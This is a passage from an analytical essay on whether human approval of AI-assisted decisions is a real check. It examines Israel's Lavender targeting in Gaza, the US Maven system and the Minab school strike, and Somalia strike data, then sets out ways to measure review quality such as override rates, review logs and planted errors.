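Lavender marked 37,000 people, but nobody has claimed that the army struck them all. Abraham cites figures from the health ministry in Gaza showing that Israel killed about 15,000 people in the first six weeks of the war, almost half of the total by April 2024. The army can't have killed everyone on the list by then, because that total was a little over 30,000 and included many women and children.

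Before a strike, officers entered people into tracking programs, one of which the army called "Where's Daddy?", and the software sent an alert when someone came home. At first, they entered several thousand people, including members of Hamas's special forces and its anti-tank units. One source said officers eventually entered everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed.

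The army then examined how many civilians an attack was expected to kill, and this could stop the attack. C., another officer, said that when this happened they moved on, because there were another 36,000 targets. B. said the army "took out thousands of people" with these systems. It is unknown how many of them Lavender had wrongly marked. Its errors could have caused fewer than 3,700 deaths, because the army did not strike everyone, or more, because a bomb on a family home can kill more than one person.

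### Which errors a check of sex could catch

Checking a target's sex can only catch errors that put a woman on the list. The officer rejects the target if a militant has given his phone to his wife, because the voice is a woman's, but approves it if he has given the phone to his son or brother. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to another man, who might then be bombed at home with his family.

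The sources said Lavender also sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants, because they communicated in similar ways, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Most police officers are men, as are most people who share a male militant's name, so checking that the target was male would let nearly all of them through.

If 700 of 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, a perfect check of sex would leave 3,000 wrongly marked men. Nobody has reported the real split, or whether the army's 10% included women. If the army had a recording of the militant, the officer could have checked whether the voice matched it, which could have caught more errors than checking sex in about the same time. This would have addressed the mistake B. considered most common, but it would not have helped a policeman whom Lavender had marked for his own behaviour.

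### Which claims rest on one officer

Abraham's article is often summarised as if all six officers had said everything in it, but support for its main claims varies:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of the six officers |
| This was the peak, and the number changed with the threshold | B. |
| Officers checked only the sex of suspected junior militants | More than one officer, with details from B. |
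| The check took about 20 seconds | B. |
| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different numbers |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One source |

The 20-second figure is therefore one man's estimate of how long he spent on each target. He had no obvious reason to make himself look careless, and he defended the software, so he was not simply a critic of the war. But he could not know how long officers in other rooms took. The claim that officers checked only the target's sex is more important and has somewhat better support.

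+972 shared its accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Guardian's report does not confirm them independently. An article carried by the NZ Herald drew on interviews with more than a dozen people. Some of its sources argued that automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants, but this does not establish how officers checked the targets.

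The New York Times came closer to corroborating Abraham's account in December 2024, in a passage the army summarised in its reply. Three officers, out of more than a hundred people interviewed, said that some units considered a person a confirmed militant simply because he was listed on Lavender. The IDF (2025) answered that it was unaware of such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It added that it could not examine the credibility of unidentified sources, who might not have known about later checks by commanders. The three officers may include some of Abraham's six, but a second newsroom did find people willing to make the claim.

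### The army's reply in 2024

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants, and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently.

The IDF (2024) published a longer statement in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. According to the statement, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also said that an analyst may not rely solely on a person's presence in Lavender.

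That last rule does not define how much an analyst needs beyond the listing, so an officer could meet it by relying on the listing and a male voice. The requirement of independent examination is much stronger, because the analyst must look at the evidence that the man belongs to an armed group. If the army enforced that requirement, B.'s account cannot describe what normally happened.

The denial that the army predicts who is a militant is harder to accept as it stands, because an Israeli officer has described a system that did so. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, who appeared as "Colonel Yoav". The colonel said the army had used a system in Gaza in May 2021 that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. He may have been describing a different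 system from Lavender, and he insisted that people took the decisions.

### The film "NAZA" and the soldiers in it

Abraham returned to the subject in a documentary with Rachel Szor, which premiered at the Venice film festival in September 2026. In *‘NAZA’* (the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage), Abraham and Szor (2026) explain that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv over three years. One soldier described knowing in real time, in hundreds of cases, that a family was at home, and then giving the clearance to bomb. Abraham and Szor conclude that the army killed civilians intentionally, a claim that goes well beyond how it checked its targets.

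The film has 24 soldiers as witnesses, four times as many as the 2024 article, but the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. Reiff (2026), an editor at +972, writes in *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot* that much of the film will be familiar to the outlet's readers. Screen Daily quotes a witness who would rather leave identification to AI than to "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas". B. had said almost exactly the same thing, and the witness may well be B. Adding the 24 soldiers to the article's six sources to get 30 could therefore count some people twice.

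The day after the premiere, the IDF objected that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or roles, or even whether they had served in the army. It repeated that only humans select and approve strikes.

On October 1 the army also complained that the film cites no directives or records and gives no specific targets, dates or places for the strikes it describes, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). The directors had also not put their allegations to the army beforehand and had declined to give it a copy. The objection is reasonable, because an army can't investigate a strike that it can't find in its files, though the directors had to protect people who feared punishment. But the army could publish how many of Lavender's suggestions its analysts rejected without knowing any witness's name.

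### Seven stages between intelligence and review

A military official gave the most detailed answer a week before that rebuttal, in i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official said targeting has seven stages, all the witnesses had served only in the first, and the army does not use AI to produce lists of targets or approve strikes. An analyst might remember a high early estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, even though a later stage had changed the weapon or the timing.

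Suppose that the first stage has gone wrong and an analyst has put forward a civil defence worker as a militant. The later stages could do different things about it:

| Stage | What happens, according to the official | What it could do for the misidentified man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence analysis | Analysts gather and cross-reference intelligence | The error arises here |
| 2. Verification | A separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate the target | Correct the error, if the officer examines the evidence afresh |
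| 3. Operational planning | Other staff choose the weapon, timing and intended effect | Very little, since they plan around a given target |
| 4. Legal review | Military lawyers assess the plan, set conditions or send it back | Correct the error only if they question the identification |
| 5. Command decision | A commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage | Stop the strike, probably for another reason |
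| 6. Real-time assessment | Staff check new surveillance or intelligence before the strike | Reveal that someone else is at the address, or new facts about the man |
| 7. Review after the strike | A separate unit assesses the outcome | Too late for him, but it could protect others |

The laws of war also require verifying who the target is, which happens mainly in the second stage. Most of the other checks depend on the result. A commander who expects a strike to kill one militant and five civilians weighs five deaths against the value of killing the militant. If the man is really a civil defence worker, the strike would kill six civilians for no military gain, but the commander would still see an estimate of one militant and five civilians.

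A later approval stage could still spare a misidentified man by accident. Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* cites defence sources who said that approval stages had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of disproportionate harm to civilians or the possible presence of hostages. One official said every officer involved could halt or object to a strike. This is evidence that later stages sometimes stopped strikes, although none of the reported reasons was mistaken identity.

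### Whether a second officer looks at anything new

Adding review stages helps only if each stage brings information that the previous one lacked. Suppose two reviewers work independently and each catch 80% of errors. The first would reduce 3,700 errors to 740, and the second would reduce those to 148. If the second sees only the summary the first approved, 740 errors may remain. When both trust the same record linking a phone to a man, neither will notice that he gave the phone to his brother.

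If B. was a first-stage analyst, a separate officer should have verified his work, but if he was the verifying officer, his 20-second check was the verification. He said that after his check, only an examination of civilian harm remained before a man was bombed. This suggests that nobody checked the identification again, though he could be wrong about what happened after the file left him.

The army makes a stronger point when it notes that intelligence officers see only part of a strike. The official said that all the interviewees served in the first stage, but the army's formal rebuttal was more careful. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the army as saying that they "usually" refer to the initial stages. The official's statement is also difficult to reconcile with the army's complaint that it could not establish what the interviewees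 did, or whether they had served at all. The official had also not seen the full film.

Descriptions of the witnesses do not establish which stage of approval they saw. The festival's page, La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), describes them as having "designed and operated" the systems, and The Film Verdict describes a range from technicians to members of elite military groups. A technician could know how the software worked without being present for a commander's decision. The officer who recalled giving clearance seems to have acted later in the process, but he might have meant an intelligence approval that a commander still had to confirm.

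### How far the later stages worked in practice

Even The Algemeiner's sympathetic *The IDF's Meticulous Targeting of Hamas in Gaza* (2023) suggests that the army did not always follow a long sequence of steps. It describes teams working in parallel to save time. In the town of Beit Hanun, small squads of fighters could be targeted for only minutes, and aircraft were already overhead. Legal experts checked strikes "when necessary", whereas the official in 2026 presented legal review as a regular stage. The two descriptions may concern different attacks, since a squad in the open could escape, while a lawyer would probably have had time to read the file on a man asleep at home.

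The sixth stage also had gaps, according to Abraham. He reported that on several occasions the army bombed a house at night when the target was not inside, because officers had not verified the target's location in real time. In its 2025 reply to the New York Times, the army accepted that in certain phases officers had lacked the time or resources for some measures to assess civilian casualties, but argued that this did not break the law. The full procedure was therefore not always feasible, although the army's concession did not cover the identification of targets.

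Whether officers had the authority to object is equally uncertain. The official quoted by Ynet said every officer could object, but according to Reiff, the film's interviewees had never seen an order refused. These accounts could both be true, because an officer who checks only for a male voice will rarely find a reason to object.

### Where the accounts conflict, and what could settle it

The officers and the army agree that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about suspected militants, and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about most of what happened in between:

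| Question | The officers | The army | Records that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Lavender produce? | A rating of how likely each person was to be a militant | Organised information from existing intelligence | The software, its training data and its stored outputs |
| Was a listing enough? | Yes for junior suspects, if the target was a man | No, an analyst had to examine each target and a second officer had to approve it | The instructions in force from late October 2023, and the target files |
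| How long did the check take? | About 20 seconds, according to B. | No published figure | Logs of which intelligence each officer opened, and for how long |
| Did the army set the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance? | Yes, at 15 or 20 for a junior militant | No, commanders assessed each strike individually | The orders, and commanders' assessments of individual strikes |
| Did later stages catch wrong identifications? | No mechanism existed to catch wrongly marked men | Several further stages could change or stop a strike | Lists of rejected targets, with the stage and the reason |

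Some of this disagreement could come from the difference between rules and practice. Nearly all of the army's denials concern what its directives permit, but busy officers can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. That would explain the accounts of the three officers in the New York Times, whose units the army said would have been violating its directives.

It would not explain Abraham's account, in which the army itself gave sweeping approval after testing a sample. The officers describe an instruction from their superiors, and the army says its rules never allowed one. Someone must have written up the results of the sample and passed on the decision. If those documents exist, they would be better evidence than further interviews. If investigators searched properly and found none, the officers' account would be much less convincing.

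The army has a plausible explanation for the claim about civilian deaths. The official said that an interviewee had probably mistaken a threshold, above which a more senior commander had to approve the strike, for a permitted number of deaths. A., one of the officers in the 2024 article, said that the army could bomb a junior militant along with 20 civilians "even without special permission", which fits a threshold for approval quite well. But A. also said that proportionality did not exist in practice, and this could still be true under a threshold if commanders treated every number below it as acceptable. Only their assessments of individual strikes could show whether they did.

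The logs would be the most direct evidence of what officers did in the 20 seconds. If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked, careful reviewers should have rejected about one in ten, and the files should contain reasons such as a shared phone or a mistaken name. If officers checked only for a male voice, almost all the rejected targets would be women. The army could publish the totals for rejections and the reasons for them without revealing a source or a method of surveillance, although it might worry about disclosing how many people it was tracking.

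As of early December 2026, no investigator with access to these records appears to have published findings on them. The army says post-strike assessments have led it to review hundreds of incidents. It has not said how many of those reviews examined why an officer had approved the target.

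## Human approval in United States strikes planned with the Maven system

The American military used the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, to plan strikes in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. On the first day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Unlike the journalists who reported on Gaza, the Pentagon's investigators could question the people who planned the strike. But the Pentagon has not published their report, so most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

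### From raw intelligence to a proposed target

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, has two main parts, as Shabibi explains in *Maven's dawn* (2026). One is image-recognition software, which developers trained on drone video and other imagery to detect people and vehicles. The other is a single display that brings all the sources of intelligence together. Air Force Times describes what the software does, and Global Security Review, which defends the military's approach, describes what people do:

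| Stage | The software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals | Analysts verify it |
| Choice of targets | Classifies possible targets and ranks them by importance | Commanders set priorities |
| Plan of attack | Recommends weapons and drafts a legal justification | Lawyers review it |
| Approval | No role | A commander decides whether to strike |

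The right-hand column describes how the procedure should work. Commanders can also ask for "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Accounts differ on how much the software proposes by itself. Air Force Times reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranks the targets and drafts the legal justifications. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. If lawyers start from a machine's draft, they may find it harder to reach an independent view, like a judge who has already seen a risk score.

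Maven makes different kinds of errors in different tasks. In Pentagon data from 2024, it was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A reviewer therefore has a lot to correct when the software picks out a vehicle in drone footage. For a building already in a military database, the software can use the stored location and description, and the danger is that these are out of date.

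Maven could also improve human review by finding relevant pictures in time for a reviewer to use them. Joseph Votel led US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, from 2016 to 2019. He told Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts.

### More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours

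American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 430 a day over the month. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours.

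Reviewers may have had more than 86 seconds for each target, because many people can work at once and they can review fixed sites long before a war starts. In one eight-hour day, 125 people could review 1,000 targets for an hour each. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they spent. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. There is no American figure to compare with the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported.

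Reports suggest that the military was short of people for this work. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal warning that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. Air Force Times reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90% and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

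### The school in Minab

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016. Satellite images also show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had its own website.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

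Officers had another chance to catch the error. They are expected to check older target data against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer. Commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly prompted officers to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

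Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### What the official inquiries have found

A preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation that would include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April.

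Central Command then held on to the report. According to Cohen's sources, it also did not order the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay arose because it had to examine failures going back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not release the findings before the November elections. The findings were still unpublished in late November.

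Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan (2026) summarises that investigation under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which mentions only the last of these factors.

### Was it the AI, the data or the human check?

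Outdated data is the best-supported explanation. Several news organisations reported it, citing different officials, and it explains why anyone would target this building. The mistake predated the war, so an officer working from a printed list would have found the same naval facility on it.

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Maven may only have passed on what the database contained. None of the published accounts suggests that its image recognition misidentified a school as a naval base. Former military officials quoted by Air Force Times blame humans rather than AI, because people had maintained the data that went into Maven.

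AI may still have weakened the human check. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. If staff took the absence of a flag as reassurance, they showed automation bias.

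This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which the software issued warnings and commanders overrode them. The two reports may concern different programs or different people. An analyst could have trusted a target because Maven showed no warning, while a senior officer dismissed the alerts for the whole list. But the remedies differ, because the analyst needed to know what Maven does not check, while the officer already knew that the information was old.

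The human check failed on either account. It is unclear whether anyone requested target vetting for the school, though a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. If comparing a file with a recent image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one day's work for 21 people. The United States also chose when to start the war, so it had some control over how much time reviewers got.

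Most likely, old data put the school on the list and a failed human check left it there. AI seems to have played a smaller part, mainly through what staff expected of it. According to CNN's sources, the commanders had the authority to order another look and knew of a reason to do so, but they did not. Someone lower down who saw only an entry for a naval facility had much less chance of stopping the strike.

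### The warnings to Congress in September 2026

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. They were concerned that targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The military maintains that AI will not replace people as the final decision-makers. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. He told Schogol that the standard is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

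The witnesses were asking whether the person who decides can check anything, and the answer covers only who decides. David Petraeus, another former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. He is probably right, but human approval did not prevent the school from being hit.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does. Software could also help to challenge such assumptions. Some targeting experts want it to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. In Minab, this check would have helped only if the person had acted on the alert.

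### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, took a longer view. Shabibi's analysis compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's introduction there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the figures, and the deaths per strike follow from them:

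| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from there being more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small the difference could well be chance.

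The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. In 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and the government loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes planned with and without Maven. Some of the strikes may not have been American, because broad criteria for inclusion risk counting other countries' attacks, as New America warns in *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*.

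Even if Maven did cause the rise, human review may not have been nominal. The software might have found more targets, and officers might have examined each one carefully. Officers might also have applied the looser rules conscientiously and approved strikes that the old rules would have forbidden. We would need to know what reviewers saw and what they rejected to tell whether their review was nominal. The data fit better with Shabibi's more cautious conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its reply to the analysis, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

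During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander, who still had to judge who was in it, called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

### Minab compared with the reports from Gaza

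The reported errors in Gaza began with the software's ratings, while the error in Minab was in a record that people had kept for years. In both cases, a reviewer who looked only at the screen would have found nothing wrong. The Minab case adds evidence that this can happen without a faulty machine prediction, and even after a warning that the information is old.

The Minab strike is only one of thousands, and it drew scrutiny because it killed so many children. We cannot infer from it how carefully officers reviewed the other targets or how many they rejected. The Pentagon's report might show who bypassed the warnings in Minab, but comparing that strike with others may be impossible. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing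 Our Ability to Control It*.

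## How to tell a real check from a nominal one

Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli army appears to have published how many computer-generated targets its officers rejected. The figure would be useful, but a low rejection rate would not prove that the review was nominal, because careful reviewers would also reject few targets if the system were rarely wrong.

### Two offices with the same override rate

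Reviewers override some outputs because they have caught an error, and others by mistake. The override rate includes both:

o = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Here o is the override rate, e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that they reject.

Suppose a northern and a southern benefits office each review 10,000 decisions by a computer program. Neither office ever rejects a correct decision, so f is zero:

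- Northern office: 10% of the decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 5% of the errors, so o = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.
- Southern office: 0.5% of the decisions are wrong and reviewers catch all of the errors, so o = 0.005 × 1 = 0.5%.

Each office overrides 50 decisions, but 950 wrong decisions get through in the north and none in the south.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. If the northern reviewers rejected 5% of all decisions at random, their override rate would rise tenfold. They would still catch only 5% of the errors, and they would also reject 450 correct decisions.

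The override rate is much more informative once someone has measured how often the system is wrong. The errors that reviewers catch can't outnumber their overrides, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. For example, if Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked, and officers rejected 1% of all the people it marked, the officers caught at most one error in ten.

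A change in the rate of disagreement is also hard to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with a system less over time, which may mean they have started to defer to it. But the rate would also fall if the software improved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. They may have noticed the tool's faults or returned to old habits.

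### Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile

Poland used a computer tool from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable unemployed people were and decide what help they could get, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). The tool scored their answers to set questions and put each person in one of three profiles. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

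Clerks at the job centres could change a profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They corrected at most a tenth of the errors if 10% of the profiles were wrong, but may have corrected nearly all of them if only 1% were. It is also hard to say what counts as a wrong profile, because there is no independent record of a person's employability, as there is of their wages.

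Other evidence makes it more likely that the check was nominal. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, the Berlin research institute that published Niklas's text. Many people treated the profile as a bar to certain kinds of help. A clerk who disagreed with a profile therefore had limited authority to act, even after considering the case carefully.

The figure could also understate how much clerks intervened. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 set answers, and a clerk who expected a bad result might have steered someone towards a different answer. This would have changed the profile without counting as an override.

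### Review times at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna measured how fast its reviewers worked. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records of a system called PXDX, which checked whether Cigna accepted the patient's diagnosis as a reason for the test or treatment. If it did not, the system sent the claim to a doctor for denial.

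Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that rate. A former Cigna doctor said they signed off 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, and former employees said doctors did not see the patients' records.

Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that its reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. After patients sued, the company also said it used technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist.

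A review of about a second can be enough for an easy case, such as a clinic billing twice for the same blood test on the same day. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, argued that it merely identified claims the company had a right to deny. But Cigna's letters told patients that a test was not "medically necessary", and medical necessity can depend on the patient's history. A doctor who hasn't opened the file can confirm that the codes don't match, but not that the patient didn't need the test.

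An average review time can hide a few careful reviews among many quick ones. If a reviewer approves 99 simple cases in one second each and spends two minutes on a difficult one, the average is only 2.2 seconds. But the average also limits how many careful reviews were possible. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, Cigna's doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, even if they had spent no time at all on the rest.

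Software can log review times automatically, but they are easy to misuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, which may have encouraged them to go faster. Requiring a minimum time would create a different problem, because a reviewer could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

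### What reviewers opened before they decided

A log of the documents each reviewer opened is better evidence than review time alone. If the patient's history was in a separate file and the doctor never opened it, the doctor can't have considered it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes its own measure, which is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. This would probably be more useful than a total count of opened files, because good reviewers don't need every document in every case.

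Logs can't detect every kind of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow a system without consulting readily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing of contrary evidence. An access log can reveal the weak form by showing that a reviewer never opened the relevant file, but it would miss the strong form because the reviewer would have opened and read the file before approving the error.

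An organisation can detect the strong form by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's output. If a doctor judges a test necessary, then changes the answer after seeing the software's "deny", without any new evidence, the record shows the system's influence. This takes longer, because the doctor has to work through the case unaided.

Logs can also make a good reviewer look bad. Before Robodebt, an Australian compliance officer could settle a case by phoning an employer, and a log of opened files would not have recorded the call.

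### Tests with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to slip outputs known to be wrong into their normal workload and count how many they reject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these outputs canaries and suggests giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

A small test would separate the two benefits offices, which the override rate can't do however many decisions it covers:

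| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 10,000 decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions that got through | 950 | 0 |
| Expected catches among 20 planted errors | 1 | 20 |
| Errors a perfect second review would find in 200 accepted decisions | About 19 | 0 |

A test with 20 planted errors is too small to tell a good reviewer from a very good one. Someone who catches 18 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

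The test should also include outputs that the organisation knows to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses this design to test AI programs that review scientific papers, but it would work for people too. The researchers made four copies of each of 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and left one copy of each unchanged to measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in the other copies, ranging from subtle to blatant, with at most one per copy from each of four categories, such as mathematics or citations.

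Once a test has measured d and f, we can rearrange the formula for the override rate to estimate how often the system is wrong:

e = (o − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose reviewers catch half of the planted errors, reject 1% of correct outputs and override 3% of their normal workload. Then e, the share of outputs that are wrong, is (3% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%), or about 4.1%. The reviewers miss half of these wrong outputs, so about 2% of all outputs are wrong and get through.

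Planting errors to test reviewers works only if those errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven, all of them passages Litvak had deleted. Reviewers could therefore do well on a test that contained only altered numbers and still fail to notice a missing document. In the Dutch benefits affair, the office lost documents that some parents had sent.

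Planted errors also can't expose a mistake in the rule that the testers apply. Suppose Robodebt's managers had planted debts with arithmetic errors. An officer who corrected every sum and approved every debt based on averaged income would have got full marks, even though averaging was the scheme's main fault.

Adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 cases increases the reviewers' workload by only 2%. But if reviewers miss a planted error, someone has to remove it before it takes effect. For a benefit payment, a hold on the file may be enough. An army could not safely put an innocent person on a live target list, so it would have to use an exercise or old cases with known outcomes. Reviewers who recognise an exercise will probably pay more attention than usual.

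### A second reviewer for a sample of cases

An organisation can also ask a second reviewer to check a random sample of the accepted outputs without seeing what the first reviewer decided. This tests real errors, so nobody has to guess what they look like. In the northern office, about one accepted decision in ten is wrong, and a careful second reviewer would discover this within a day or two. If the second reviewer finds no errors in 300 accepted decisions, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, provided that the reviewer would recognise an error.

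Comparing the work of two imperfect reviewers can also show roughly how many errors both missed. Suppose Anna and Ben separately check the same 1,000 outputs. Anna finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, including 20 that Anna also found. Anna therefore caught two-thirds of the errors Ben found. If she also caught two-thirds of all the errors, there are 60 in total. Together they found 50, so they both missed about ten.

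The estimate assumes that Anna and Ben are no more likely to catch the same errors than they would be by chance. If both miss the difficult ones, more errors remain than it predicts. Litvak found that the errors different AI systems caught only partly overlapped, so together they caught 93 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best one. But however many more checks the same systems ran, they might still have missed the seven deletions.

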